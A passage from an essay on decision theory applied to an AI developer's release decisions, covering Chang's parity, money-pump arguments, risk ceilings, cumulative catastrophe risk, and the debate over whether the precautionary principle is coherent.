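Neither reply applies easily to the release of an AI system. A board does not have the last word on how bad a catastrophe would be for everybody else, and the stakes are about as high as they can be. Chang thinks that once we accept gaps in our rankings in small cases, we should stop assuming that ignorance explains apparent gaps in large ones. That seems fair, but it doesn't show that any particular board has learned all it could.

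Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, defends Chang's account and proposes testing whether a choice would still be hard if the chooser knew every relevant fact and every relevant value. For a release decision, the test should assume that the board knows the probabilities of the outcomes, not the outcomes themselves, because a board that knew for certain whether a catastrophe would follow would find the choice easy in almost every case.

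John Broome explains such cases by vagueness. "Better" may have no sharp boundary, just as no exact number of grains makes a heap. As A's benefit rises from 80 to 140, A goes from clearly worse than B to clearly better, but there may be no exact point at which it overtakes B. A board could treat each exchange rate in its range as one acceptable way of making "better" precise.

Chang rejects the view that hard choices are cases of vagueness because we may settle a vague matter any way we like, and hard choices don't seem to be like that. A defender of the view could answer that laws draw somewhat arbitrary lines, such as speed limits, on serious matters, and nobody concludes from this that road deaths are trivial.

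In 1986, Joseph Raz concluded from the small-improvement argument that some options are incomparable, meaning that no relation of value holds between them. One reason to doubt this is that A and B are clearly comparable when A's benefit is below 80 or above 140, and it would be odd if all comparison failed in between. According to Goodman, Chang's own objection is that people facing hard choices sometimes rationally conclude that they have most reason to take one of the options.

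Chang thinks the options in such cases are "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equally good. It holds between options that are very different in kind but in the same neighbourhood of value overall. Unlike equality, it is not transitive, because A-plus can be on a par with B, and B with A, even though A-plus is better than A.

Parity goes further than the idea that value is imprecise. In *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, Chang compares her view with Derek Parfit's. Parfit held that differences in value can be large or small without any unit to measure them. Achieving a lifetime's goal adds far more to a life than a gourmet meal does, but nobody could say it adds 6.4 times as much. Chang agrees, but she takes Parfit to keep the three usual relations (better, worse and equal), and she thinks he should have added parity as a fourth.

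The relation ≽ does not distinguish parity from incomparability, because in both cases neither option is at least as good as the other. Parity and incomparability differ in what the chooser may do next.

### Gather evidence, draw a line, pick or commit

| Explanation | How A and B stand | What the board should do |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | They have a true order that nobody has found | Gather evidence |
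| Vagueness | "Better" has no sharp boundary here | Draw a line |
| Incomparability | No relation of value holds between them | Pick either |
| Parity | They are close in value and different in kind | Commit to one |

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang argues that tossing a coin is always permissible under uncertainty, incomparability or vagueness if we consider only how the options relate to one another, but never permissible when the options are on a par. In that case, the chooser should put her will behind some feature of one option, which gives her a new reason to choose it. For example, a board might commit to being a company that does not expose the public to avoidable risk, and would then have a reason to choose B.

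Her claim about uncertainty assumes that nobody can learn more about the two options before choosing, but a developer often can. In the example, a month's delay reduces the benefit by 2 units, so even a modest chance of learning something decisive about the safeguards would justify waiting. A coin toss makes sense only after the board has run out of useful tests.

*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) doubts that picking arbitrarily is wrong in every hard choice. It also questions Chang's proposal that machines which make choices for people should recognise hard choices, stop, and wait for a human, noting that people have long let ordinary computer programs make decisions even though those programs cannot recognise hard choices either. Goodman goes further than Chang. He thinks a person has to make the commitment first, because a machine-learning system needs an objective that reduces everything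 to one number. For example, he considers several definitions of fairness to be on a par, and holds that only people can commit to one of them.

For a release decision, the larger difficulty is whose commitment counts. A person who commits to a career lives with most of the consequences, but when a board commits to a broad release, other people would bear most of the risk. The board's commitment gives the board a reason to release, but it may not give those people one.

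### Hard choices with many people involved

Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, extend Chang's idea from a single chooser to the many groups an AI system affects. They argue that no formula can settle what "safe" means for a system, and that developers need ongoing channels for people to object. They use "hard choice" to mean a point in development where the options matter about equally, there is no common standard for measuring them, and people have to deliberate before engineers can build anything.

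Dobbe and colleagues think other researchers have each unknowingly adopted a view of vagueness, and that each view favours one kind of feedback. Researchers who assume a precise answer exists try to learn people's preferences from their behaviour. Those who think values cannot be compared tend to favour rejecting some technologies altogether, such as facial recognition. A third group thinks meanings depend on what a community agrees on, and looks for outcomes that are fair under an agreed definition. Dobbe and colleagues would use all three kinds of feedback and add organised dissent, at four stages.

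| Stage | Dilemma | What people have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Inclusion or resolution | Who takes part, and how the group reaches a decision |
| Choosing what the model represents | Too few features or the wrong ones | What the system will be unable to take into account |
| Optimisation | Verification or validation | Whether the system meets its specification, and whether it is safe in real use |
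| Integration | Exit or voice | Whether people can leave the system, and whether they can change it |

An earlier version of *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) discusses a real dispute over Rekognition, a tool Amazon sold for searching collections of images. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used it to look for matches between public arrest photographs and members of Congress. Of the members it wrongly matched, 40 per cent were people of colour. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the confidence threshold lower than Amazon recommended for such a sensitive task.

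Dobbe and colleagues think the two sides meant different things by safety. Amazon meant that Rekognition worked as agreed with its customers, and the ACLU meant that the public would not suffer from mistaken identifications. At the design stage, Amazon could have built in limits on how customers used the tool, or let it extract whatever signals made it most accurate. At deployment, the choice was between treating Rekognition as a private product, which customers can leave for a competitor, or as something like a public utility, in which people have rights whether or not they are customers. Private certification might be enough for a product, but a utility would need public accreditation.

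This dispute may not involve parity, because Amazon and the ACLU could each have had a complete but different ranking. Channels for dissent would be useful in that case too, so the proposal does not depend much on Chang's theory.

Someone who distrusts a chatbot can exit by no longer using it, but nobody can opt out of a pandemic or a loss of human control, so people have only voice against catastrophic risks like these. If dissent persists, Dobbe and colleagues want developers to keep open the option of not building the system. They do not make this automatic, so a group that has heard everybody may still have to choose between A, B and C without a ranking.

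### Taking the sugar

A board that does not rank some outcomes against each other also has to rank gambles over those outcomes. Caspar Hare's *Take the Sugar* (2010) compares two gambles that offer the same pair of unranked prizes, one of them with a small bonus added. To apply this to the releases, let B-plus be B with 2 more units of benefit, and suppose a fair coin decides each plan's outcome.

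| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | A | B |
| Plan 2 | B-plus | A-plus |

Both plans give an even chance of a broad release and an even chance of a restricted one, and Plan 2 adds 2 units either way, which seems a good reason to choose it. But if the coin lands heads, Plan 2 leads to B-plus where Plan 1 would have led to A, and if it lands tails, Plan 2 leads to A-plus where Plan 1 would have led to B. The board cannot rank either pair, so it knows before the toss that Plan 2's result will not be better than Plan 1's would have been.

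The reasoning for Plan 2 relies on stochastic dominance. One gamble stochastically dominates another if, for every outcome, it gives at least as high a chance of something at least as good as that outcome, and for some outcome a higher chance. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, count the principle that a dominating gamble is better among the most widely accepted in decision theory, since it is compatible with many attitudes to risk. The reasoning against preferring Plan 2 relies on a principle that compares the plans separately under heads and under tails. By this principle, Plan 2 cannot be better than Plan 1 if its outcome is at least as good as Plan 1's under neither heads nor tails.

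Hare rejects that second principle and would take the bonus. Tarsney and colleagues list Ralf Bader and Wlodek Rabinowicz as agreeing with him. Miriam Schoenfield accepts the principle, as do Adam Bales and his co-authors, so in their view the board is not obliged to choose Plan 2. Their position is known as deferentialism, because the board defers to the preferences it would have if it knew how the coin had landed.

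Bader's *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) argues that we should rely on stochastic dominance even if some outcomes cannot be compared. Francis and Gustafsson, in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, reach the same conclusion after trying to rebut two defences of the opposing view, one based on what a fully informed person would prefer and the other on the idea that only final outcomes matter.

 

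The case for taking the bonus seems stronger, because the labels on a fair coin should not matter. If we swapped heads and tails in Plan 2, it would lead to A-plus whenever Plan 1 leads to A, and to B-plus whenever Plan 1 leads to B, and everyone agrees that Plan 2 would then be better. Deferentialists have to hold that swapping the labels makes a difference.

A board with a range of exchange rates takes the bonus without further argument, because Plan 2's expected score is 2 units higher than Plan 1's at every rate from 5,000 to 20,000. At 5,000, Plan 1 scores 65 and Plan 2 scores 67. At 20,000, the scores are 20 and 22.

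### Sharing the sugar

In a paper later titled *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, Tarsney and colleagues use a related puzzle to argue that rankings of outcomes have no gaps. Suppose an artist's life, a, and a banker's life, b, are unranked against each other, and a slightly better artist's life, a⁺, is also unranked against b. A fair coin decides the lives of two people.

| | Lottery 1, heads | Lottery 1, tails | Lottery 2, heads | Lottery 2, tails |
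|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | a | b | a⁺ | b |
| Second person | b | a | a⁺ | b |

Lottery 1 always produces one artist and one banker, and Lottery 2 produces two artists or two bankers. If a and b are unranked, each outcome of Lottery 2 seems unranked against each outcome of Lottery 1. Under the first principle, Negative Dominance, one lottery is not better than another if none of its possible outcomes is at least as good as any possible outcome of the other. So Lottery 2 is not better than Lottery 1.

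But each person has an even chance of a and b under Lottery 1, and an even chance of a⁺ and b under Lottery 2. By a principle called Personal Good, one lottery is better overall than another if it gives some people stochastically better prospects and everyone else prospects at least as good, provided that nobody's chance of existing changes. So Lottery 2 is better, which contradicts the first result.

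The proof also assumes that if two lives are unranked against each other, so are outcomes that differ only in who has which life, and that a small improvement to one of two unranked options leaves them unranked. Tarsney and colleagues find these assumptions hard to deny, and they extend the argument to groups of people and to the comparison between a life and never existing. The last extension matters for human extinction because some philosophers hold that a world with additional people is unranked against a world without them.

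Lederman generalizes the puzzle by showing that, for sufficiently varied incomplete preferences, Negative Dominance conflicts with Independence, one of the four axioms of expected utility. Option D from the earlier example illustrates the conflict. With rates from 5,000 to 20,000, D is unranked against A and against B, yet a coin toss between A and B dominates D. A board that uses a range of rates therefore has to reject Negative Dominance.

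Tarsney and colleagues think that rejecting Negative Dominance is the most natural response for people who believe in gaps, especially those who explain gaps by vagueness. If each rate is an acceptable way of making "better" precise, and the coin toss is better than D at every rate, it is reasonable to call the toss better. Someone who believes in parity may find this harder to accept, since the toss will leave the board with a release that is not better than D. Deferentialists cannot reject Negative Dominance, because the principle they rely on implies it.

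The alternative is to reject Personal Good. Some egalitarians do, because it gives no weight to inequality in the final result. Catastrophic risk provides another reason. Suppose everyone alive faces a 1 per cent chance of an early death, and the same people will exist whatever happens. Personal Good does not distinguish between independent risks and a 1 per cent chance that everyone dies together. Anyone who thinks the second case is worse, for reasons other than the loss of future people, has to reject the principle. The argument is therefore weaker for a board worried about catastrophe than for someone deciding between careers.

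### The money pump

The best-known argument against gaps is about trades over time. Suppose a company has made the broad release A. Its board cannot rank A against B, which is restricted access, so its ranking doesn't rule out switching to B. A month later the board considers opening access again, with no new safeguards. This option, A-minus, is also unranked against B, so the ranking doesn't rule it out either. If the company makes both switches, it ends with the same risk it started with and 2 fewer units of benefit.

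Philosophers call such a series a money pump because, in the usual version, somebody collects a small fee at each trade. A board that considered A and B exactly tied would avoid the money pump. The board might move from A to B, but it would stay with B because it would consider A-minus worse.

The company could make the same round trip again. If each trip lowers the value of the broad release by 2 units and B keeps its full value, the broad release is worth 82 after nine trips. A tenth would reduce it to 80, making B better, and the board would refuse to return to it. The width of the gap therefore limits the loss. If delay also reduces the value of B, the two releases stay unranked as their values fall, and the losses can continue for much longer.

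Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) argues that this kind of vulnerability shows that incomplete preferences are irrational. This is harder to argue than the case against circular preferences, because someone who prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X has a positive reason to accept every trade in the circle, whereas a board with incomplete preferences can refuse any of the trades. Gustafsson replies that a rational person who foresees all the trades should not even be permitted to end up with less than she could have kept for free.

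Gustafsson also assumes that what is rational at each choice depends only on what the chooser can still reach, which he calls decision-tree separability. Once the company has moved to B, it can no longer reach A, so the board should choose between B and A-minus as though A had never been available. If the gap in the ranking makes either choice permissible, the whole losing series is permissible, and Gustafsson blames the gap for this result.

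### Remembering past options and keeping to a plan

Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) disputes the common belief that mathematicians have proved that any agent which does not maximise expected utility will pursue a strategy worse than another available to it. The theorems people cite, including von Neumann and Morgenstern's, assume completeness rather than derive it from the avoidance of losses. Thornley proposes that an agent with an incomplete ranking should never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down, a rule Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also rely on. A board that follows this rule may move from A to B, but not then to A-minus, which is worse than A.

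The rule violates separability because it treats two companies differently even though they now have the same options, values and evidence. After making the restricted release B, a company that never had the opportunity to make the broad release at its full value may move to A-minus, but the first company, which had that opportunity, may not. Gustafsson would say that an opportunity lost a month ago should make no difference to what is rational today.

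A defender of the rule can reply that, over the full sequence of choices, only the first company would have exchanged A for A-minus, which is the mistake the money pump is meant to expose.

 Separability is plausible as long as we judge choices one at a time, and much less so if we judge whole courses of action.

Another reply is to choose a plan at the start and keep to it. From A, the board has three plans: stay at A, move to B and stay there, or move to B and then to A-minus. The third is worse than the first, so the board rules it out and adopts either of the others. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) gives a formal rule of this general kind and argues that an agent can follow it without being vulnerable to money pumps.

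Keeping to a plan has its own drawbacks. A board that has moved to B must refuse A-minus later, although its ranking at that moment gives it no reason to refuse. It also has to foresee its options, which is difficult for a company that does not know what its next system will be able to do. The gap in the board's ranking did leave it free to choose either plan at the start, which a complete ranking without ties would not have done. But once the board has settled on B, it behaves just like a board that ranked B above A all along, and critics conclude that the gap no longer affects its decisions.

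Someone who avoids a certain loss may still miss out on gains. *Why Not Subagents?* gives the example of two people who share a pizza and accept a change of topping only if both prefer it. The essay argues that they would do better by agreeing in advance to accept some changes that one of them would otherwise veto. The same can happen on a company's board. Suppose the company has made release B, and one board member uses a rate of 5,000 while another uses 20,000.

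| Proposal | Benefit | Risk, in percentage points | Value at 5,000 | Value at 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widen access | +10 | +0.08 | +6 | −6 |
| Add a safeguard | −6 | −0.08 | −2 | +10 |
| Both together | +4 | 0 | +4 | +4 |

If the proposals arrive separately, the board vetoes each one, although together they would give the company 4 more units of benefit at no extra risk. Deciding case by case loses this benefit, but the board does not need a complete ranking to avoid the loss. Its partial ordering already ranks the package above B, so the board only has to consider the two proposals together.

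### A series of scaling decisions

A company that trains ever more capable systems faces many such choices in a row. Suppose it starts with B, and each new system adds 10 units of benefit and 0.1 percentage points of risk to the existing totals. Each step is then a net gain of 5 units at a rate of 5,000 and a net loss of 10 units at a rate of 20,000, so each system is unranked against the one before.

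| Steps taken | Benefit | Probability of catastrophe | Score at 5,000 | Score at 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 0.1% | 55 | 40 |
| 1 | 70 | 0.2% | 60 | 30 |
| 5 | 110 | 0.6% | 80 | −10 |
| 10 | 160 | 1.1% | 105 | −60 |

This series is not a money pump, because the company never holds anything worse than what it turned down. A step is unranked if its added benefit divided by its added risk is between 5,000 and 20,000. The ratio for several steps together is a weighted average of the separate ratios, so it is in the same range. The last system is therefore unranked against the first, however long the series is. Thornley's rule would allow every step.

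At the start, the board's system is better than holding back at every rate in the range. After five steps, its system scores −10 at the highest rate, while holding back scores −4, so the two are unranked. The board's ranking permitted each step, yet the company has exchanged a system that every member could defend for one that some members would rather not have.

A board with a single rate would take every step on these terms if its rate were below 10,000 and none if it were above, so it would not drift in this way. It would stop partway only if later steps offered less benefit or more risk than earlier ones.

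The company can end up worse off if it changes direction. Suppose it takes one step and then withdraws the new system. This removes the added risk but reduces the benefit by 12 units, because customers have come to depend on the system. The withdrawal is unranked too, since it is a net loss of 7 units at the low rate and a net gain of 8 at the high one. The company now has the same risk as B but a benefit of 58, which is 2 units worse than B.

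Thornley's rule would forbid the withdrawal, because the result is worse than an option the company has already turned down. So in this example, a rule meant to prevent losses allows any number of steps toward greater risk but forbids reversing them. If tests showed the new system to be far more dangerous than the board had thought, keeping it would also be worse than B. The rule would then forbid both options, and a sensible version of it would have to let the board choose the better one, which is to withdraw.

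Planning ahead rules out taking the step and then withdrawing, but it leaves the company free to stop after any number of steps. Where to stop depends on why the systems are unranked. If the cause is ignorance, the board should wait at each step for evidence that might settle the comparison. If the cause is vagueness, the board should choose one rate for the whole series, because using 7,000 for one decision and 15,000 for the next could lead it to scale up and then withdraw at a loss. If the cause is incomparability, the board has no reason to stop at any particular step. On Chang's view, a commitment the board made for the first system could still give it a reason at the tenth, at least if members who have joined since regard the commitment as their own.

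## Formal results on catastrophe: strict priority, thresholds and precaution

To avoid drifting into ever greater risk, a board could always choose the option with the lowest probability of catastrophe, or it could set a maximum probability and choose the most beneficial option below it. Under either rule, some risks are unacceptable whatever the benefit. Each rule violates at least one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and gives strange results when risks are very small or very numerous.

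### What continuity requires

The continuity axiom implies that some lottery between a release's benefits and a catastrophe is exactly as good as not releasing. Even the slightest benefit therefore makes some risk of catastrophe worth taking. With an exchange rate of 15,000, meaning that a catastrophe is as bad as 15,000 units of benefit are good, a hundredth of a unit of benefit justifies a risk of up to 1 in 1.5 million.

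People seem to accept a tiny extra chance of dying for a small gain, as when someone drives across town to save a few pounds. But the driver is risking mainly her own life for her own gain, so we can infer little from her choice about whether a company may risk everybody's.

The axiom is also weaker than it may sound. It puts no limit on k, so a board could set k at a trillion and still satisfy it. Some risks can still be too large for any achievable benefit to justify. If no release could bring more than 1,000 units of benefit and k is a million, a board using a single scale would reject any release with a risk above 0.1 per cent, as if it had set a ceiling on risk.

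### Why strict priority fits no single scale

Strict priority violates continuity but satisfies the other three axioms if benefit settles ties between equal risks. It requires the board to consult two utility functions in order, as does the assistant that Benavoli and colleagues describe.

With only four options, any exchange rate above 75,000 gives the same ranking. But if A's benefit rose to a million units, A would rank above C at any rate below about 208 million. A large enough benefit would reverse the order at any rate the board picks.

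No function can score every combination of risk and benefit in the order that strict priority requires. Suppose one could. At each level of risk, a benefit of 1 would score higher than a benefit of 0, with an interval between the two scores. These intervals could not overlap, because every option at a lower risk must score above every option at a higher one. Each interval would contain a fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as levels of risk. But mathematicians can put all the fractions in a list, and Georg Cantor proved that no list contains every real number between 0 and 1, so there are more possible levels of risk than fractions.

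### The four options again

Here is what the board chooses under strict priority and under several ceilings, if it takes the greatest benefit available below the ceiling.

| Rule | Options it allows | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | C | C |
| Ceiling of 0.01% | None | None |
| Ceiling of 0.05% | C | C |
| Ceiling of 0.2% | B and C | B |
| Ceiling of 1% | All four | A |

The choice depends only loosely on where the ceiling is set, since any ceiling from 0.1 per cent to just under 0.5 per cent leads to B. A ceiling of 0.01 per cent is below the risk of holding the system back, so the board would need a second rule for that case, probably to choose the option with the lowest risk.

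A board could also weigh benefit against risk among the options whose risk is below the ceiling. With a ceiling of 1 per cent and a rate of 15,000, it would choose B, since B scores 45 and A scores 25.

### When any difference in risk decides

Strict priority is easiest to accept when one option is certain to lead to disaster and the other is certain not to. The philosopher Michael Huemer, in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010), asks how it applies when disaster is only possible. He finds three natural answers: the priority applies at any probability above zero, only at certainty, or above some threshold in between. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith had raised a similar objection to absolute moral prohibitions in 2006.

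If strict priority applies at any probability above zero, even a tiny difference in risk decides the choice. Suppose the company could offer its system to hospitals alone, with a benefit of a million units and a risk of 0.0201 per cent. Holding back (C) carries a risk of 0.02 per cent, so strict priority selects it because of a difference of one in a million. No test of an AI system could detect such a difference, so the choice would depend on noise in the estimates. The board could not stop at C either. If deleting the system cut the risk to 0.01 per cent at a loss of 500 units, the board would have to delete it, and then use whatever resources it had left on any measure that reduced the risk further.

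A one-in-a-million risk to about eight billion lives amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which is a serious reason for caution. But multiplying deaths by their probability puts catastrophe on a single scale with other outcomes. It supports a very high exchange rate between them, but not the infinite rate that strict priority requires.

If the priority applies only when catastrophe is certain, it never affects a release, because none of the four options makes catastrophe certain. The board would go back to weighing benefits against risks.

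Huemer considers keeping zero tolerance by applying it to something people can be sure about, such as their own intentions. A pilot may know that he does not intend to kill civilians, even if he does not know whether his bombs will. Huemer doubts that people can be completely certain even of their intentions, since some may be unconscious. A company's conduct is easier to check. A board can be nearly certain whether its staff ran the agreed tests, so a rule never to release an untested system can be absolute without forbidding everything. But the rule does not set how much risk is acceptable once the test results are in.

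### Just above and just below a ceiling

The third answer, a threshold, avoids these extremes but treats nearly equal risks in opposite ways. With a ceiling of 0.2 per cent, the board could make a release with a risk of 0.199 per cent and a benefit of 61, but not one with a risk of 0.201 per cent and a benefit of 1,000. It would also prefer the first release to B, although the first has nearly twice the risk and only one more unit of benefit.

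All legal limits are somewhat arbitrary in this way. A driver going one mile an hour over the speed limit is hardly more dangerous than one just under it, but a clear limit is still useful because people can check it and cannot argue their way around it. That defence is weaker where nobody can measure a risk to within a tenth of a percentage point.

A ceiling also conflicts with independence. Suppose the board tosses two coins, makes the broad release A if both land heads, and otherwise makes the restricted release B. This plan has a risk of exactly 0.2 per cent and an expected benefit of 70, so under the ceiling it ranks above B, which has a benefit of 60. Yet if both coins land heads, the plan requires the board to make release A, whose risk of 0.5 per cent is above the ceiling. The board could apply the ceiling again after the toss, but it would then have to forbid a plan whose total risk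 was within the limit.

### Twenty releases at 0.1 per cent

A company that makes twenty releases like B, with independent risks of 0.1 per cent each, never breaks a ceiling of 0.2 per cent. The probability that at least one leads to catastrophe is

1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 1.98 per cent,

which is nearly ten times the ceiling. After a hundred such releases it is about 9.5 per cent. If the risks are not independent, the total can be lower. Twenty systems that would all fail through the same flaw, in the same circumstances, might together carry little more than 0.1 per cent. The total cannot exceed 2 per cent, however the risks are related.

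Huemer frames the problem using a principle he calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". If each of two acts is permissible whether or not we do the other, then doing both should be permissible. A limit on the risk of each act violates this principle if the total risk also matters. Huemer compares this to criminal trials. If courts convict on anything less than certainty, over many trials they will almost certainly punish somebody innocent, even if each verdict meets the standard of proof.

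The reverse happens with protective measures. In Huemer's example, a donor thinks that supporting great art outweighs relieving poverty if the chance of a masterpiece is high enough. Two artists each fall just short of that chance, so neither deserves the money alone, although the two together do. Similarly, a board that ignored any reduction in risk smaller than 0.05 percentage points would reject twenty safeguards that each cut risk by 0.01 points, and so miss a total reduction of about 0.2 points.

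*On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (Stefánsson 2018) proves a more general result about parts and wholes. Someone who prefers one option to another in every part should prefer it overall, provided the parts do not affect one another. For example, someone who prefers Boston to Miami in every season should prefer living in Boston. A rule that sets a ceiling on risk violates this principle if it allows any trading of risk for benefit below the ceiling. Suppose the ceiling is 0.2 per cent, and a coding assistant and a biology assistant each carry a risk of 0.15 per cent. Each can be worth releasing on its own, but the rule forbids releasing both because the combined risk is about 0.3 per cent, even if neither product makes the other more dangerous.

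Boyer-Kassem, in *Comment*, disputes how widely Stefánsson's results apply. He draws on the theory of judgement aggregation, which studies how a group can combine its members' opinions on connected questions. Conflicts between verdicts on parts and verdicts on wholes are familiar in that theory.

### A ceiling on the total, and a level too low to count

The natural reply is to cap total risk. Whether one release is permissible then depends on which others the company makes, so the condition in Huemer's principle no longer holds and the paradox disappears. But nobody can then approve a release by looking at it alone. Stefánsson thinks a planner would have to evaluate every product she will ever consider at the same time, which is impossible.

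A running account would be more practical. Under a total ceiling of 0.2 per cent, the company could make two releases at 0.1 per cent each but would have to refuse a third, even one identical to the first two. To use the allowance well, it would need some idea of what it might want to release later. Somebody also has to decide whose total counts, and over what period. If ten companies each had a ceiling of 0.2 per cent, their releases could together carry a risk of almost 2 per cent.

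A ceiling on total risk also brings back a kind of exchange rate between benefit and risk. Suppose three proposals each carry a risk of 0.1 per cent and offer benefits of 60, 40 and 30. A company with a total allowance of 0.2 per cent would accept the first two and refuse the last, as it would with no ceiling and an exchange rate between 30,000 and 40,000. But if better proposals arrive, a company with a ceiling has to become more selective, whereas a company with a fixed rate would accept them all and take on more risk.

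Another reply keeps strict priority but applies it only to risks above a threshold. Risk analysts call the idea that people may ignore very small risks the *de minimis* principle. If the board counts any risk below 0.15 per cent as zero, B and C tie on risk and it chooses B for its benefit. The hospital release also becomes acceptable. Unlike with a bare ceiling, the board can still choose when every option is over the threshold, because it picks the one with the lowest risk. But a difference between 0.500 and 0.501 per cent would still outweigh any benefit, and twenty risks below the threshold still add up. To limit the combined risk, the board would have to apply the threshold to its whole programme of releases, which has the same difficulties as a total ceiling.

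### Peterson's theorems and Boyer-Kassem's reply

The precautionary principle has appeared in international treaties on health and the environment since the 1980s. The Rio Declaration of 1992 contains a mild version, under which governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures where serious or irreversible damage threatens. Hardly anyone would deny this, as Stefánsson remarks, but a principle has to be more definite to help a board choose between releases.

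Martin Peterson's *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006) argues that no version of the principle can reasonably guide decisions that may lead to fatal outcomes. He proves two impossibility theorems. The second, which is the more powerful, uses four conditions:

1. Precaution: if two options could lead to equally bad catastrophes, neither of them negligibly unlikely, and one option is sufficiently more likely to do so, the other is better.
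2. Trade-off: if ordinary outcomes become worse on balance, some more than negligible reduction in the likelihood of catastrophe makes up for this exactly.
3. Dominance: if one option does at least as well as another in every possible state of the world, the other is not better.
4. Ordering: preferences are complete and transitive.

No ranking satisfies all four. Peterson regards the last three as reasonable and rejects the first, although he thinks the principle may still guide what people believe.

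In *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, Thomas Boyer-Kassem (2017) accepts the logic of the incoherence argument but disputes its premises. He mainly disputes the trade-off condition, which people who believe in precaution already reject because they think some outcomes are so bad that even enormous benefits cannot make up for them. He adds that it may be unfair to balance an economic gain in one place against deaths in another, so a theory should not assume that all values can be put on one scale.

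Boyer-Kassem calls both points incommensurability, but the first is closer to strict priority, and only the second allows for unranked options. The difference matters because a range of exchange rates leaves some options unranked but still permits trades. If k is between 5,000 and 20,000, offsetting an extra 0.1 percentage points of risk takes 5 units of benefit at the lowest rate and 20 at the highest. No single benefit offsets the risk exactly at every rate, so the trade-off condition fails. But any benefit of 20 units or more is enough at every rate.

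Stefánsson therefore replaces "exactly" with "at least". This also answers the philosopher Daniel Steel's objection that people with only rough categories, such as "poor" and "catastrophic", cannot say what would balance exactly. Stefánsson thinks most people accept the weaker condition, and gives AI research as an example. Many people know of warnings about catastrophic AI but still support the research because it promises fewer traffic deaths and more accurate diagnoses. Their support is evidence of what people accept, though some may think the catastrophic risk is negligible.

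Even the weaker condition is a problem for a rule that ignores small differences in risk. Option D from the earlier example has a benefit of 75 and a risk of 0.3 per cent. Suppose a board ranks options by benefit when their risks differ by up to 0.25 percentage points, and puts the safer option first when they differ by more.

| Comparison | Difference in risk | Better option |
|---|---|---|
| D against B | 0.2 points | D |
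| A against D | 0.2 points | A |
| B against A | 0.4 points | B |

The board prefers D to B, A to D and B to A, and this cycle leaves it open to a money pump. Stefánsson proves that any rule combining this kind of precaution with the weaker trade-off condition can produce an intransitive ranking if likelihoods can be raised far enough. The result doesn't require completeness or dominance.

Boyer-Kassem also objects that Peterson's precaution condition compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each option. In his example, a repair team at a leaking nuclear plant must choose between an action that would kill them in any of several unlikely situations and one that would kill them in only a single, somewhat more likely situation. Peterson's condition favours the first action, even if its total risk is higher. By the same reasoning, a release with ten routes to catastrophe at 0.05 per cent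 each could look safer than one with a single route at 0.1 per cent. Stefánsson replies that the condition should apply only where each option clearly has one possible catastrophe. A board that assesses pandemics, cyberattacks and loss of control separately would have to combine them before applying the condition.

### Stewart's theorems

In their next exchange, Peterson (2017) defended his conclusion in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, and Boyer-Kassem (2017) maintained his objections in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*. Peterson suggested that a similar theorem would hold for incomparable options, and Boyer-Kassem doubted that anyone could prove it.

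Rush Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, proves two results. He assumes only that the board picks out one or more acceptable options from any set, not that it can rank them. Two options may both be acceptable because they tie or because they are unranked relative to each other. Some likelihoods may also be impossible to compare.

Stewart's first theorem uses two conditions. Under the precaution condition, an option is unacceptable if an available alternative is less likely to bring a catastrophe, and two options that are equally likely to bring one are both acceptable. The swap condition applies to an option that is more likely to bring a worse outcome than a better one. If exchanging the situations in which these two outcomes occur makes the better one more likely, only the new option is acceptable.

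Suppose two release plans differ only in what happens when safeguards fail.

| State of the world | Probability | Plan 1 | Plan 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards hold | 99.7% | Benefit | Benefit |
| First kind of failure | 0.2% | Catastrophe with recovery | Catastrophe without recovery |
| Second kind of failure | 0.1% | Catastrophe without recovery | Catastrophe with recovery |

Each plan has a 0.3 per cent chance of catastrophe, so both are acceptable under the precaution condition. But Plan 1 is Plan 2 with the two catastrophes swapped, and the milder one is more likely under Plan 1, so only Plan 1 is acceptable under the swap condition. The contradiction does not depend on a complete ranking or on dominance, so Boyer-Kassem cannot avoid it by saying that some values are incommensurable.

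He could avoid it more simply by dropping the second half of the precaution condition, which treats all equally likely catastrophes alike. That half is also hard to defend, because A and A-minus carry the same risk, and so it would make a pointless month's delay acceptable. Stewart grants that a believer in precaution may want other considerations to decide such cases. A board that minimises the total probability of catastrophe, and then uses severity and benefit to break ties, satisfies both the rest of the precaution condition and the swap condition.

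His second theorem has no such clause. Its precaution condition is close to Peterson's, which makes an option unacceptable if it is sufficiently more likely than the alternative to bring an equally bad catastrophe. The other condition requires only at least one exception, a pair of options with the same possible outcomes in which the riskier one is acceptable even though its catastrophe is sufficiently more likely. The two conditions contradict each other almost directly. The theorem therefore gives a believer in precaution no new reason to accept trade-offs, but it shows that gaps in a ranking cannot reconcile the two conditions. The board with rates from 5,000 to 20,000 finds both A and B acceptable. If 0.4 percentage points is a sufficient difference, that board violates this precaution condition, however unsure it is about its values.

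### Trade-offs first, then the worst case

Stewart thinks the conflict may arise because people try to apply both kinds of reasoning at once. He proposes applying them in order. The board first keeps every option that is best under at least one acceptable set of probabilities and values, a test he takes from the philosopher Isaac Levi. Baldwin's "justifiable" policies pass the same test. From those options, the board then chooses the one with the highest expected score in its worst case.

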